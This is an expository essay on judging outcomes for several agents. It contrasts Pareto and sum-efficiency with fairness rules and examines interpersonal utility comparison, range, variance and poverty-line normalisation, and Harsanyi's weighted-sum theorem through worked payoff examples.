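# Efficiency and Fairness in Judging Outcomes for Several Agents, and the Assumption That Their Utilities Add Up

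## What efficient, fair and additive mean

When several agents act together, welfare economists, game theorists and ethicists ask which outcome is best for the group. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. With a single agent, the best outcome is whichever one that agent ranks highest, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the usual criteria for judging joint outcomes all reduce to this one. With two agents, the criteria can favor different outcomes. One outcome may suit the first agent and another the second, so calling either best overall requires a rule for combining their interests. The most common rule adds up what the agents get and picks the outcome with the highest total, which many writers call the efficient one. Other rules consider how the benefits are distributed among the agents, and their defenders usually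 appeal to fairness.

### Games, laws and the absence of laws

In game theory, a game consists of some agents, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent, with higher numbers for results it prefers. "Utility" means much the same thing here. A joint strategy is one choice of action for every agent. An agent's payoff depends on the whole joint strategy, so it cannot secure a result just by choosing its own action well.

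The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates this with Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers with mortars who guard a mountain pass. Each must stay or flee. If both stay, they stop the enemy but almost surely suffer injuries, for a payoff of 2 each. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them, for a payoff of 1 each. If only one stays, he dies (0) and the other escapes unharmed (3). Each soldier does better by fleeing whatever the other does, because he gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays and 1 instead of 0 if the other flees. So both flee and get 1, although both could have had 2.

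A rule binding both soldiers would help them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, define a social law as a restriction on the actions available to the agents. In their set-up, a central authority offers the law, the law takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and the authority then guarantees that everyone complies. A law against fleeing would move the soldiers from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so each has a reason to accept it. Below, "law" means any such restriction, including one that leaves the agents only a single joint strategy. An agent's no-law payoff, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement payoff, is what it gets, or can expect, if the agents adopt no law. For each soldier it is 1.

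The soldiers' case is easy, and so are the cases that Shoham and Tennenholtz study. They consider only symmetric games, in which agents who act alike receive the same payoff. A law that tells everyone to do the same thing therefore gives everyone the same payoff. Whichever such law yields the highest total is also the best one for each agent, and there are no unequal shares to dispute. Problems arise when a law gives agents different payoffs.

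### Four outcomes for two agents

Suppose two agents can adopt a law that prescribes joint strategy A, B or C. If they adopt none, the result is D.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Payoff of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D (no law) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The total is highest under A, but agent 2 gets 0 there, less than the 1 it gets without a law. The worst-off agent does best under C, where both agents get 4. B lies between A and C. Its total is one point lower than A's, but agent 2 gets 3 instead of 0. All three laws have a far higher total than D, but only B and C make both agents better off than they would be without a law.

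Which of these is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and the literature has no single one. Garrido-Merchán presents both the sum and "egalitarian welfare", the payoff of the worst-off agent, which ranks C first. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a joint policy fairness-optimal when it has the highest product of payoffs. Here that is B, with a product of 18 against 16 for C. Economists who study the division of goods often ask whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own, but a table of payoffs does not contain enough information to answer that. "Fair" is therefore best read as a general label for judgements about how payoffs are distributed among agents, and anyone making such a judgement has to state the rule they are using.

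### Two senses of "efficient"

"Efficient" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An outcome is Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no available alternative is better for one agent and worse for none. In the example, A, B and C are all Pareto efficient. Agent 2 loses a point in moving from C to B and three more in moving from B to A, while agent 1 loses by moving in the other direction. Only D is not Pareto efficient, because both agents prefer B and C to it. Agent 2 is worse off under A than under D, so a Pareto efficient outcome can still be worse for somebody than having no law.

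An outcome is sum-efficient when it has the highest total of payoffs. This is what "efficient" usually means in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for collective choices among agents whose preferences are private. Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, describe a group of friends choosing a film. The efficient film is the one whose total value to the friends is highest, and those who get their way can pay something to those who do not. In the table above, only A is sum-efficient.

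Sum-efficiency is a stronger requirement than Pareto efficiency. Every sum-efficient outcome is Pareto efficient, because any alternative that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a higher total. The converse fails. No alternative improves on C without hurting someone, yet C's total is only 8. Murphy notes the same relation and illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each gains most by staying on course while the other swerves. The Pareto-efficient results there include (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), with totals of 9, 12 and 9. Pareto efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the total or who gets it.

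The difference between efficiency and fairness is often hard to see in familiar examples. In the soldiers' game, the joint strategy with the highest total, both staying, is also the one where the worst-off soldier does best. Garrido-Merchán uses a similar game, the prisoner's dilemma, to show that different criteria pick out different outcomes. Agents who follow their own interest do act differently there from what the other criteria recommend, but the sum and the worst-off rule both select mutual cooperation. Someone who has met only such games could easily conclude that a high total and a decent minimum go together.

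Published work also confuses the two senses. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of how several learning programs can train together, defines Pareto efficiency in the standard way but then describes it as a focus on maximising the sum of all agents' utilities. C is a counterexample to that description. A correct definition can still mention the total. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) calls an allocation Pareto optimal when no other allocation has a higher total while leaving every agent at least as well off. This is equivalent to the usual definition, because if nobody loses, the total rises exactly when somebody gains, and there are no losses to weigh against that gain.

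Economists have a similar confusion. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, complains that most textbooks pass over the ethical difference between Pareto efficiency, which rests on voluntary changes that benefit all parties, and the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency used in public policy, which requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Most policies hurt someone, so the Pareto principle cannot rank most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Nicholas Kaldor proposed a broader test in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers. If the payoffs in the table were sums of money, the step from D to A would pass, since agent 1 gains 9 and agent 2 loses 1. The entry also gives what seems the most damaging objection to this test. If the gainers do compensate the losers,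 everyone ends up better off and the Pareto principle alone would approve the result. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and it is little comfort that they could have been compensated. Wight accepts the looser standard, but argues that it is ethically palatable only in a society that already has basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability.

### Two senses of "additive"

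"Additive utility" also has two meanings, which have little to do with each other. In work on dividing resources, it usually means that the value one agent places on a bundle of goods equals the sum of the values it places on the separate items. In the other sense, the value of an outcome for several agents is the sum, possibly weighted, of their utilities. Endriss and colleagues use both ideas within a few pages and define them separately, the first as a property that an agent's utility function may have and the second as a measure of social welfare.

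Endriss and Maudet's *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* has an example that shows the difference between utility that is additive over goods and utilities that are added across people. Bob and Mary are to divide a bottle of wine and an empty glass. Bob values the glass at 3, the wine at 12 and the pair at 15, so his utility is additive over goods. Mary values the glass at 5, the wine at 7 and the pair at 17, which is five more than the two items separately, because each is worth more to her with the other. Her utility is not additive over goods, but it can still be added to Bob's. If Bob takes the wine and Mary the glass, the total is 12 + 5 = 17. If Mary takes both, it is 0 + 17 = 17. The two divisions are equally good by the sum, although Bob gets nothing in the second. Conversely, even if two people both had additive values for goods, a third person could still refuse to judge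 a division by the sum of their utilities.

The two kinds of additivity sometimes appear in the same result, which may be why people confuse them. Suppose every agent values each item at either 1 or 0, and values a bundle at the sum of its items. Endriss and Maudet report that agents who trade one item at a time, and accept any trade that helps someone and hurts no one, will end at an allocation with the highest possible total utility. If an agent holds an item that is useless to them but that another agent wants, handing it over hurts no one and raises the total by 1. Trading stops only when every item that anyone wants is held by an agent who wants it. With values that are additive over goods in this way, the Pareto-efficient allocations are the same as the sum-efficient ones. The shares can still be very unequal, because an agent who starts with every item and wants them all will keep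 them all.

From here on, "additivity" means additivity across agents. It is a stricter condition than additive separability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a measure of social welfare as additively separable when it is a sum of separate terms, each of which depends on one individual's well-being. The terms need not be the utilities themselves. If they are the square roots of the payoffs, for example, B comes first in the table, with about 4.2 against 4 for C and 3.2 for A. A person may therefore accept that social value is a sum but deny that it is the sum of utilities. Adding utilities also assumes that they are measured in the same unit for every agent, since rescaling one agent's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total.

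### A default and two questions

Endriss and colleagues observe that research on multi-agent systems, the field of computer science that studies programs acting together, has usually taken the sum for granted, whereas welfare economists compare several notions of social welfare and give the position of the worst-off a prominent place. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which deals with an AI agent acting for several people who discount the future at different rates, still measures a strategy by the sum of their discounted payoffs. It defends this measure by pointing out that a designer can make one person count for more by multiplying that person's rewards by a weight, though the result is still a sum. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) is more cautious. It lists the sum and the payoff of the worst-off as common choices and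 repeats an older point from economics, that any specific formula for social welfare requires value judgements.

The fields do differ, but summing is also a default in parts of economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still commonly add up people's willingness to pay, despite repeated criticism from welfare economists.

For societies of software agents, Endriss and colleagues treat the choice of measure as a technical design decision that depends on the application. Where several owners have jointly paid for an earth observation satellite, each should get a fair share of its time, and a rule based on the worst-off agent's utility may suit best. In an online market where the agents have no obligations to each other, the sum of utilities is a reasonable measure of overall profit. This is sensible advice for a designer, but the choice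 also matters to the agents' owners. Endriss and Maudet point out that owners would want to know a society's principles before sending a program to negotiate in it, since they will have to live with the outcome.

We can ask whether the sum of payoffs is the right measure of an outcome for several agents, and under what conditions the joint strategy that maximises it is acceptable to all of them. Answering one question does not settle the other. Agent 2 might grant that A is the best outcome overall and still refuse to sign, because it can get 1 without an agreement. Two firms might agree to maximise their joint profit and split it without either believing that total profit is what makes an outcome good.

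## Adding payoffs requires a common unit

The totals in the table of four outcomes assume that a point for agent 1 is worth the same as a point for agent 2. The numbers in that example were stipulated, but in practice they have to be measured. The standard method measures each agent's utility separately, so it doesn't establish how one agent's points compare with another's.

### Utilities measured from gambles

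In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard method for inferring an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles, in the book that founded game theory. Agent 2 likes C best and A least, so we give C the number 1 and A the number 0. To place B, we offer agent 2 a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise, and vary p until agent 2 is indifferent. If agent 2 is indifferent at p = 3/4, B gets the number 3/4. If agent 2 is indifferent between D and the same gamble at p = 1/4, D gets 1/4. The method assumes that the agent can rank all gambles, that tiny changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses their order. Under those conditions, ranking gambles by the expected value of these numbers gives the agent's own ranking.

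The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. The table gives agent 2 payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the same numbers multiplied by 4 and predict the same choices. Adding 100 to each payoff would not change the predictions either. In general, if a function u ranks gambles correctly by expected value, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. A single agent's choices do determine the ratios of differences between its payoffs, so on every such scale the step from A to B matters three times as much to agent 2 as the step from B to C. But the choices do not determine how large either step is compared with a step for agent 1.

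### Changing the unit changes the winner

Suppose someone measures agent 2 on a scale with units a third of the size, so that all its payoffs are multiplied by 3.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| D (no law) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

C now has the highest total instead of A, although neither agent's preferences have changed. If we multiply agent 2's payoffs by k, the totals for A, B and C are 10, 6 + 3k and 4 + 4k. A wins when k is below 4/3, B wins when k is between 4/3 and 2, and C wins when k is above 2. So the sum can select any of the three laws, depending on k, which the agents' choices do not determine. The totals are the same whether k represents a change of unit or a decision to give agent 2 more weight.

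Some judgements stay the same when an agent's payoffs are rescaled. On any scale, agent 2 is worse off under A than with no law, because this compares only agent 2's own payoffs. Changing the unit also doesn't affect a ranking of outcomes by the product of payoffs, since tripling agent 2's payoffs triples every product and leaves their order unchanged.

### What each rule needs to compare

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen worked out how to state exactly which comparisons a rule relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen first specified which changes to the numbers leave the real information untouched, then required a rule to rank the outcomes the same way after any such change. A rule can use less information when more changes count as harmless. The table below lists the main cases, from least information to most.

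| What the numbers can tell us | Changes that make no difference | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's ordering | Any order-preserving change, different for each agent | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Each agent's own differences | a₁u₁ + b₁ for agent 1, a₂u₂ + b₂ for agent 2 | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels across agents | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Payoff of the worst-off agent |
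| Differences across agents | The same a for everyone, a separate b for each | Sum |
| Levels and differences across agents | The same a and the same b for everyone | Both of these |
| Levels, differences and a common zero | The same a for everyone, no b | Also sums of powers such as square roots |

Arrow's conditions come from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. A rule must handle any combination of utilities, produce a complete and consistent ranking, and prefer an outcome that everyone prefers. It must rank any two outcomes using only the agents' utilities in those two, and not let one agent dictate the ranking. With three or more outcomes, no rule can meet all these conditions using only each agent's ordering of the outcomes. Sen showed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do not solve this problem as long as each agent has a separate scale. Comparing utilities between agents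 helps, and Blackorby and Bossert, in an introduction to the field, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

The running example shows why the sum and the worst-off rule need different information. To choose between A and B by the sum, we only need to know whether agent 2's gain of 3 exceeds agent 1's loss of 4. If we add 100 to each of agent 2's payoffs, every total rises by 100 and A still wins, so the sum needs a common unit but no common zero. The same change does affect the worst-off rule (often called maximin). Agent 1 now has the lower payoff in every outcome, so the rule switches from C to A, which is agent 2's least favorite. If we instead replace every payoff of both agents by its square root, maximin still selects C, because the same agent is worst off in each outcome, but the sum switches from A to B. Maximin therefore needs payoff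 levels to be comparable between agents, but not payoff differences.

Even if a common zero is all we can compare across people, such as a poverty line, we can rank outcomes by how many people fall below it and let a designated person break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule less compelling than the other two, which seems right, since it ignores how far below the line anyone is. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when utility levels and differences are both comparable, the feasible rules must ignore a range of facts about distribution.

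### Whether agents can be compared

Listing the comparisons that a sum requires does not show that anyone can make them. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) explains why they are difficult for economists, who tend to reduce well-being to preference. A preference relates one person to outcomes. If Jim prefers x to y, that may show that x is better for Jim, but it does not show how Jim in x compares with Sheila in y. Around the middle of the twentieth century, most economists concluded that they should avoid such comparisons. Lionel Robbins had argued in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". He denied that science can establish the comparison but left open whether ethics may make it, which is a narrower claim than the one people often draw from his argument.

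John Harsanyi thought that people make comparisons between people through what he called imaginative empathy. To compare Phil in one outcome with Jim in another, a spectator imagines having Phil's circumstances, upbringing and tastes, then Jim's, and asks which she would rather have. Her ranking of whole lives, tastes included, is an "extended preference". Harsanyi assumed that all spectators would have the same extended preference.

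Adler finds two faults in comparing lives through empathy. First, a spectator cannot acquire every attribute of another person and still be herself. If nobody could have been born to different parents, for instance, she cannot imagine herself as the child of Jim's parents, and her comparison leaves something out if parentage affects how well Jim's life goes. Second, she may have the wrong kind of preference. If she prefers the life of an honest poor man to that of a rich swindler on moral grounds, her preference does not show which of them is better off.

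Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning concern for the person who lives the life. A spectator need not become Jim to want things to go well for him. Adler also drops the assumption that all spectators agree, and derives comparisons from many sympathetic spectators. This seems more realistic, but the resulting ranking of lives may have gaps, which could matter a good deal for a sum. If reasonable spectators put the factor k in the running example anywhere between 1 and 3, they have not ruled out any of the three laws.

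Others doubt that extended preferences can make comparisons between people possible. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that if preferences are the only source of information about well-being, then such comparisons are impossible, and he takes this as a reason to reject the premise. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, are less troubled by the concept but still find it an unpromising way to defend the theory that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Comparisons are easier on accounts that take welfare to consist of resources, or of what people are able to do and be, because they then largely involve comparing what people have.

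*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) instead treats the comparison as a value judgement from the start. Karni and Weymark need such a judgement even for a single agent. Sen and Weymark had objected that the expected-value form of utility is only a convenience. If we cube an agent's positive utilities for gambles, the new numbers still rank the gambles in the same order, though they are no longer expected values. So the agent's choices alone cannot show that equal steps on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale are equal gains in well-being. Karni and Weymark reply that we may decide to treat them as equal when judging outcomes, and may do the same for steps belonging to different agents.

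Other economists infer the comparison from the choices of whoever ranks outcomes for the group. If that observer is indifferent between two options, and moving from one to the other helps Jim and hurts Sheila, the observer has in effect set a rate of exchange between his gain and her loss. This describes the observer's comparison but does little to justify it. The value-judgement view at least makes clear that people who disagree about units are disagreeing about how much each agent ought to count. But if we accept that view, we can no longer present the highest total as an ethically neutral finding.

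### Range normalisation and relative utilitarianism

Several writers have proposed general rules for putting separate scales on a common footing. The best known gives every agent's worst outcome the number 0 and its best outcome the number 1. The new utility of an outcome x is

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Adding up these numbers is called relative utilitarianism. In the running example, agent 1's payoffs run from 1 to 10 and agent 2's from 0 to 4. The new totals are 1 for A, 1.31 for B, 1.33 for C and 0.25 for D, so C ranks just above B. Multiplying agent 2's original payoffs by 9/4 before adding them to agent 1's gives the same ranking.

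Karni and Weymark derive the rule from four axioms:

- **Expected utility.** Every individual's preferences, and the social ranking, satisfy the consistency conditions for gambles.
- **Strong Pareto.** If nobody prefers q to p, then p is socially at least as good as q, and it is strictly better if somebody prefers it.
- **Independent prospects.** For each individual there is a pair of gambles between which that person has a preference and everybody else is indifferent.
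- **Impartiality.** If exactly two people disagree about p and q, everyone else is indifferent, and the two have preferences of equal strength, then p and q are socially equal.

They measure strength of preference by how far a choice moves a person along the 0–1 scale, which is the same as the change in that person's chance of getting their best outcome. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the first three axioms make social value a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. Independent prospects guarantees that there are two gambles such that moving from one to the other raises Jim by some amount d on his scale and lowers Sheila by d on hers. By Impartiality, the two gambles are socially equal, so Jim's weight times d equals Sheila's weight times d, and their weights are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of people.

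The proof is sound, but the impartiality axiom already assumes the 0–1 scale. If we measured strength of preference in another unit, such as standard deviations, the same steps would give equal weights in that unit. Karni and Weymark give several reasons for their measure, including that a difference in probability is a natural gauge of intensity, but they call all of these reasons contentious. They also don't claim that the axioms provide a compelling case for using the rule.

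The oldest complaint about the 0–1 scale is that "best" and "worst" mean different things to different people. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a rich and a poor person facing small gambles over a dollar. Winning the dollar is the best outcome for each, so the scale counts it equally. The scale also rewards expensive tastes, because it treats someone content with a cheap meal and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets that food. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) reports that defenders of the scale often reply that they never meant it to measure how much people enjoy things, and that they treat everyone's best outcome as equal because they think it fair. This answers the objection that people don't enjoy their best outcomes equally, but a critic can still ask why it would be fair to count the rich person's dollar and the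 poor person's equally.

A more technical objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the agents consider only A, B and C. Agent 1's payoffs then run from 4 to 10, and the totals are 1, 1.08 and 1, so B wins. Now add D, which both agents like less than B or C. Agent 1's range grows from 6 to 9, while agent 2's stays the same because A is still agent 2's worst outcome. Agent 1's gain from choosing B over C shrinks from a third of its range to two ninths, so C wins. Karni and Weymark describe a similar reversal, caused by an extra option that is extreme for only one person, and concede that it is arguably unsatisfactory. Because relative utilitarianism uses only each agent's separate scale, Arrow's theorem implies that it must violate one of his conditions. It violates the one that says the ranking of two outcomes depends only on what agents get in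 those two.

One reply is to require independence only from options that lie between each agent's best and worst, as some derivations of relative utilitarianism do. Adding such an option does not change the scale. Another reply is to fix the scale over a wider set of options than those now available. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes "narrow" scales, which we reset for each decision, from "broad" ones, which cover all the decisions an agent might face. Narrow scales can produce cycles, favoring A over B, B over C and C over A when the options come in pairs. They also treat every decision as equally important to everyone. A broad scale avoids both problems, and it does not change when we add an irrelevant option to today's list. However, we have to know how good today's options are for each agent compared with everything else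 that might have come up, and we rarely do. I think the broad scale is the better reply in principle, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made the 0–1 scale attractive.

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often normalise utilities for practical reasons, which Aziz (2019) collects in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Normalising gives every agent an equal say and prevents an agent from getting every item just by reporting enormous values for all of them. Agents can still cheat in subtler ways. In the running example with all four outcomes, agent 1 prefers B to C and can make B win by claiming to find C as bad as D, which lowers C's total from 1.33 to 1.

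Aziz also offers a defence that involves no comparison between agents. If an outcome achieves, say, half of the highest possible normalised total, no alternative gives every agent at least twice as much and some agent more than twice as much. This remains true however we rescale the agents' utilities. The guarantee is useful for an algorithm that can only approximate the best outcome, but it doesn't help us choose between A, B and C, which are all Pareto efficient.

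### Variance normalisation

The range of a scale depends on two outcomes and ignores the rest. *Statistical normalization methods* argues that this gives some agents too much influence, and proposes dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average:

u(x) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of u over the possible outcomes.

The paper deals mainly with how a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, a problem it treats as formally the same as comparing people's utilities. In its main example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is fine. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family.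 If each theory's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. Similarly, an agent who sees every outcome as either perfect or terrible gets its way far too often against one who makes finer distinctions. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation reduces the first agent's influence, because utilities bunched at the two extremes have a large spread.

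A geometric argument also supports giving every agent's utilities the same standard deviation. With n outcomes, we can plot an agent's utilities as a point in n-dimensional space. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on how the sum ranks the outcomes. We can then measure an agent's influence by its distance from that line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's utilities, so making the distances equal makes the standard deviations equal. The argument depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we use the largest difference in any single coordinate instead, the same reasoning gives the 0–1 scale. The paper acknowledges that ordinary distance is not obviously the right choice, and supports it with a separate argument about voting power, in which a little extra weight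 should bring each theory the same expected benefit.

In the running example, with the four outcomes counted equally, the standard deviations are about 3.27 and 1.58. Equalizing them amounts to multiplying agent 2's payoffs by 2.07, just enough for C to win. The main fault is that a standard deviation requires a weight for every outcome, and the agents' preferences do not justify equal weights or any others. Leaving out D lowers the factor to 1.47, and B wins. Keeping D but listing B as three laws that differ only in wording gives a factor of 1.96, and B wins again. Such duplicates do not affect the 0–1 scale. The paper suggests weighting options by how likely the decision-maker originally thought they were to arise, but people's expectations differ, so comparing people requires imposing one set of expectations on all of them.

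### A scale fixed at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber start from a different worry, about people who differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose each person's utility depends on how much they consume. If utility is scaled from 0 at the lowest consumption to 1 at the highest, a cautious person has higher utility than a bold one at every level in between, as if disliking risk made them better off. For some combinations of preferences, sharing resources to maximise the sum of these utilities also gives one person almost everything, even when there is enough to lift everyone out of poverty.

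Their alternative makes an extra unit of consumption worth the same to everyone at the poverty line z. The utility of consuming x becomes

(u(x) − u(z)) / u′(z),

where u′(z) is the slope of the person's utility function at z. Suppose the line is at 100, the bold person's utility is simply x, and the cautious person's is the square root of x. The bold person's new utility is x − 100 and the cautious person's is 20(√x − 10). At a consumption of 64 they have −36 and −40, and at 144 they have 44 and 40. The cautious person is now worse off on both sides of the line. An extra unit is worth about 1.25 to the cautious person at 64, where the bold person gets 1, but only 0.83 at 144.

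Fleurbaey and Zuber show that, when nobody enjoys risk, this scale follows from two requirements for a fixed population. The ranking must respect unanimous preferences over gambles, and it must never count a transfer as a loss if it goes from someone above the poverty line to someone below it and neither crosses the line. For populations that can change, they derive the scale from the idea that a group facing a shared risk is better off if its members mind risk less. New options don't move the poverty line, so the scale also avoids the objection about irrelevant extremes.

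The rule's main fault is that, above the line, more risk-averse people have a weaker claim on resources. Some evidence suggests that illness makes people more averse to risk. If so, under the rule, sick people who are not poor should have only part of their medical costs covered, leaving them with the illness and part of its cost. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that this may seem harsh, and note that utilitarian rules in general tend to penalise the sick at high incomes if illness has this effect. The scale also needs a good that everyone consumes and a level of it that means the same for everyone. The running example specifies neither, so we cannot use the formula to tell whether A, B or C has the highest total.

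## Harsanyi's argument that social value is a weighted sum

A common unit lets us add payoffs, but it gives us no reason to add them rather than multiply them or look only at the smallest. The classical utilitarians said little about why we should add. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone but never explained why. Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He started from principles about risk and showed that anyone who accepts them must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider this a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the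 last century.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns gambles over a set of outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
3. If nobody prefers gamble q to gamble p, then p is socially at least as good as q, and it is strictly better if somebody prefers it.

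The axioms are the conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Independence, the condition about mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, causes the most problems below. The third premise is called ex ante Pareto because it compares people's prospects before chance settles the result.

Now pick a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ for each individual i, and another, V, for the social ranking. If the premises hold, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every outcome x,

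V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

One gamble is then socially better than another exactly when it has the higher expected weighted sum. The constant b affects no comparison.

Harsanyi's original third premise was weaker, requiring only that society be indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Hänni (2023) points out in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* that a society could satisfy this premise by ranking gambles according to minus the sum of its members' utilities. The stronger premise rules this out and makes the weights positive. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2007) explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that the weights are also unique, up to a common multiple, if for each person there is some pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference.

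### A proof with two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who will each receive a fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can measure each person's utility from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. On these scales, an apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The social scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find the social value *x* of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

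Consider two ways of using a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated gamble | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | Ann coconut, Bob coconut |
| Anti-correlated gamble | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

Ann has the same prospects in both gambles, an even chance of an apple and otherwise a coconut. Bob also has the same prospects in both. The gambles differ only in whether Ann and Bob do well together or separately, and neither of them cares about that. By ex ante Pareto, the two gambles are equally good. Since the social ranking goes by expected value,

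½x + ½ · 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry),

and therefore x = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry). The value of giving both people something they like is the value of doing so for Ann alone plus the value of doing so for Bob alone.

It remains to connect these two terms with Ann's and Bob's own utilities. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. The choice makes no difference to Bob, so ex ante Pareto makes these options equally good for society as well. If w is the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, then V(apple, coconut) = wa. In the same way V(coconut, strawberry) = vs, where v is the social value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. So

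x = wa + vs,

which is a weighted sum. If w is 0.7, v is 0.3, a is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the outcome is worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57. The formula also applies to two bananas, which are worth 1, so w and v must add up to 1, but nothing in the proof determines how large each of them is.

The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, and they think it harmless because ethical theory can consider outcomes that are merely possible. The running example violates it because no outcome gives agent 1 a payoff of 10 and agent 2 a payoff of 4. But the theorem holds without it. Hänni uses linear algebra to show that if social value were anything other than a weighted sum plus a constant, we could change the social value by shifting probability between outcomes while leaving every individual indifferent.

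The running example contains such a shift. Suppose someone scores each outcome by the product of the payoffs and ranks gambles by their expected score. Let the first gamble give B with probability 15/16 and D otherwise, and let the second give A with probability 9/32 and C otherwise. Agent 1 expects about 5.69 from either gamble and agent 2 expects about 2.88, so both are indifferent. The expected product is 16.9 for the first gamble and 11.5 for the second, so this rule ranks the first well above the second although neither agent prefers it. Multiplying the agents' expected payoffs instead would make the gambles equally good, but the social ranking would then violate independence.

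### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's premises exclude only outcome D in the running example. As we saw earlier, A, B and C can each come first, depending on how heavily we weight agent 2's payoffs. The theorem therefore gives no special support to A, even though A has the highest unweighted total.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, first in 1953. An impartial observer ranks outcomes as she would if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. She follows expected utility theory, and when she imagines being Ann for certain, she ranks gambles as Ann does. She treats giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry as an even gamble between being Ann with an apple and being Bob with a strawberry. The value of this gamble is the average of the two utilities. With a fixed number of people, ranking outcomes by the average is the same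 as ranking them by the total.

Harsanyi believed that equal weights followed from this "without any additional ethical postulates", a phrase *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes with some surprise. But the equal chances apply to utilities on the observer's own scale. She must first decide how good it is to be Bob with a banana compared with being Ann with one, and in the running example A, B or C can come first depending on how she makes such comparisons. The thought experiment prevents her from favoring herself, but she still has to make the comparisons between people that any sum requires.

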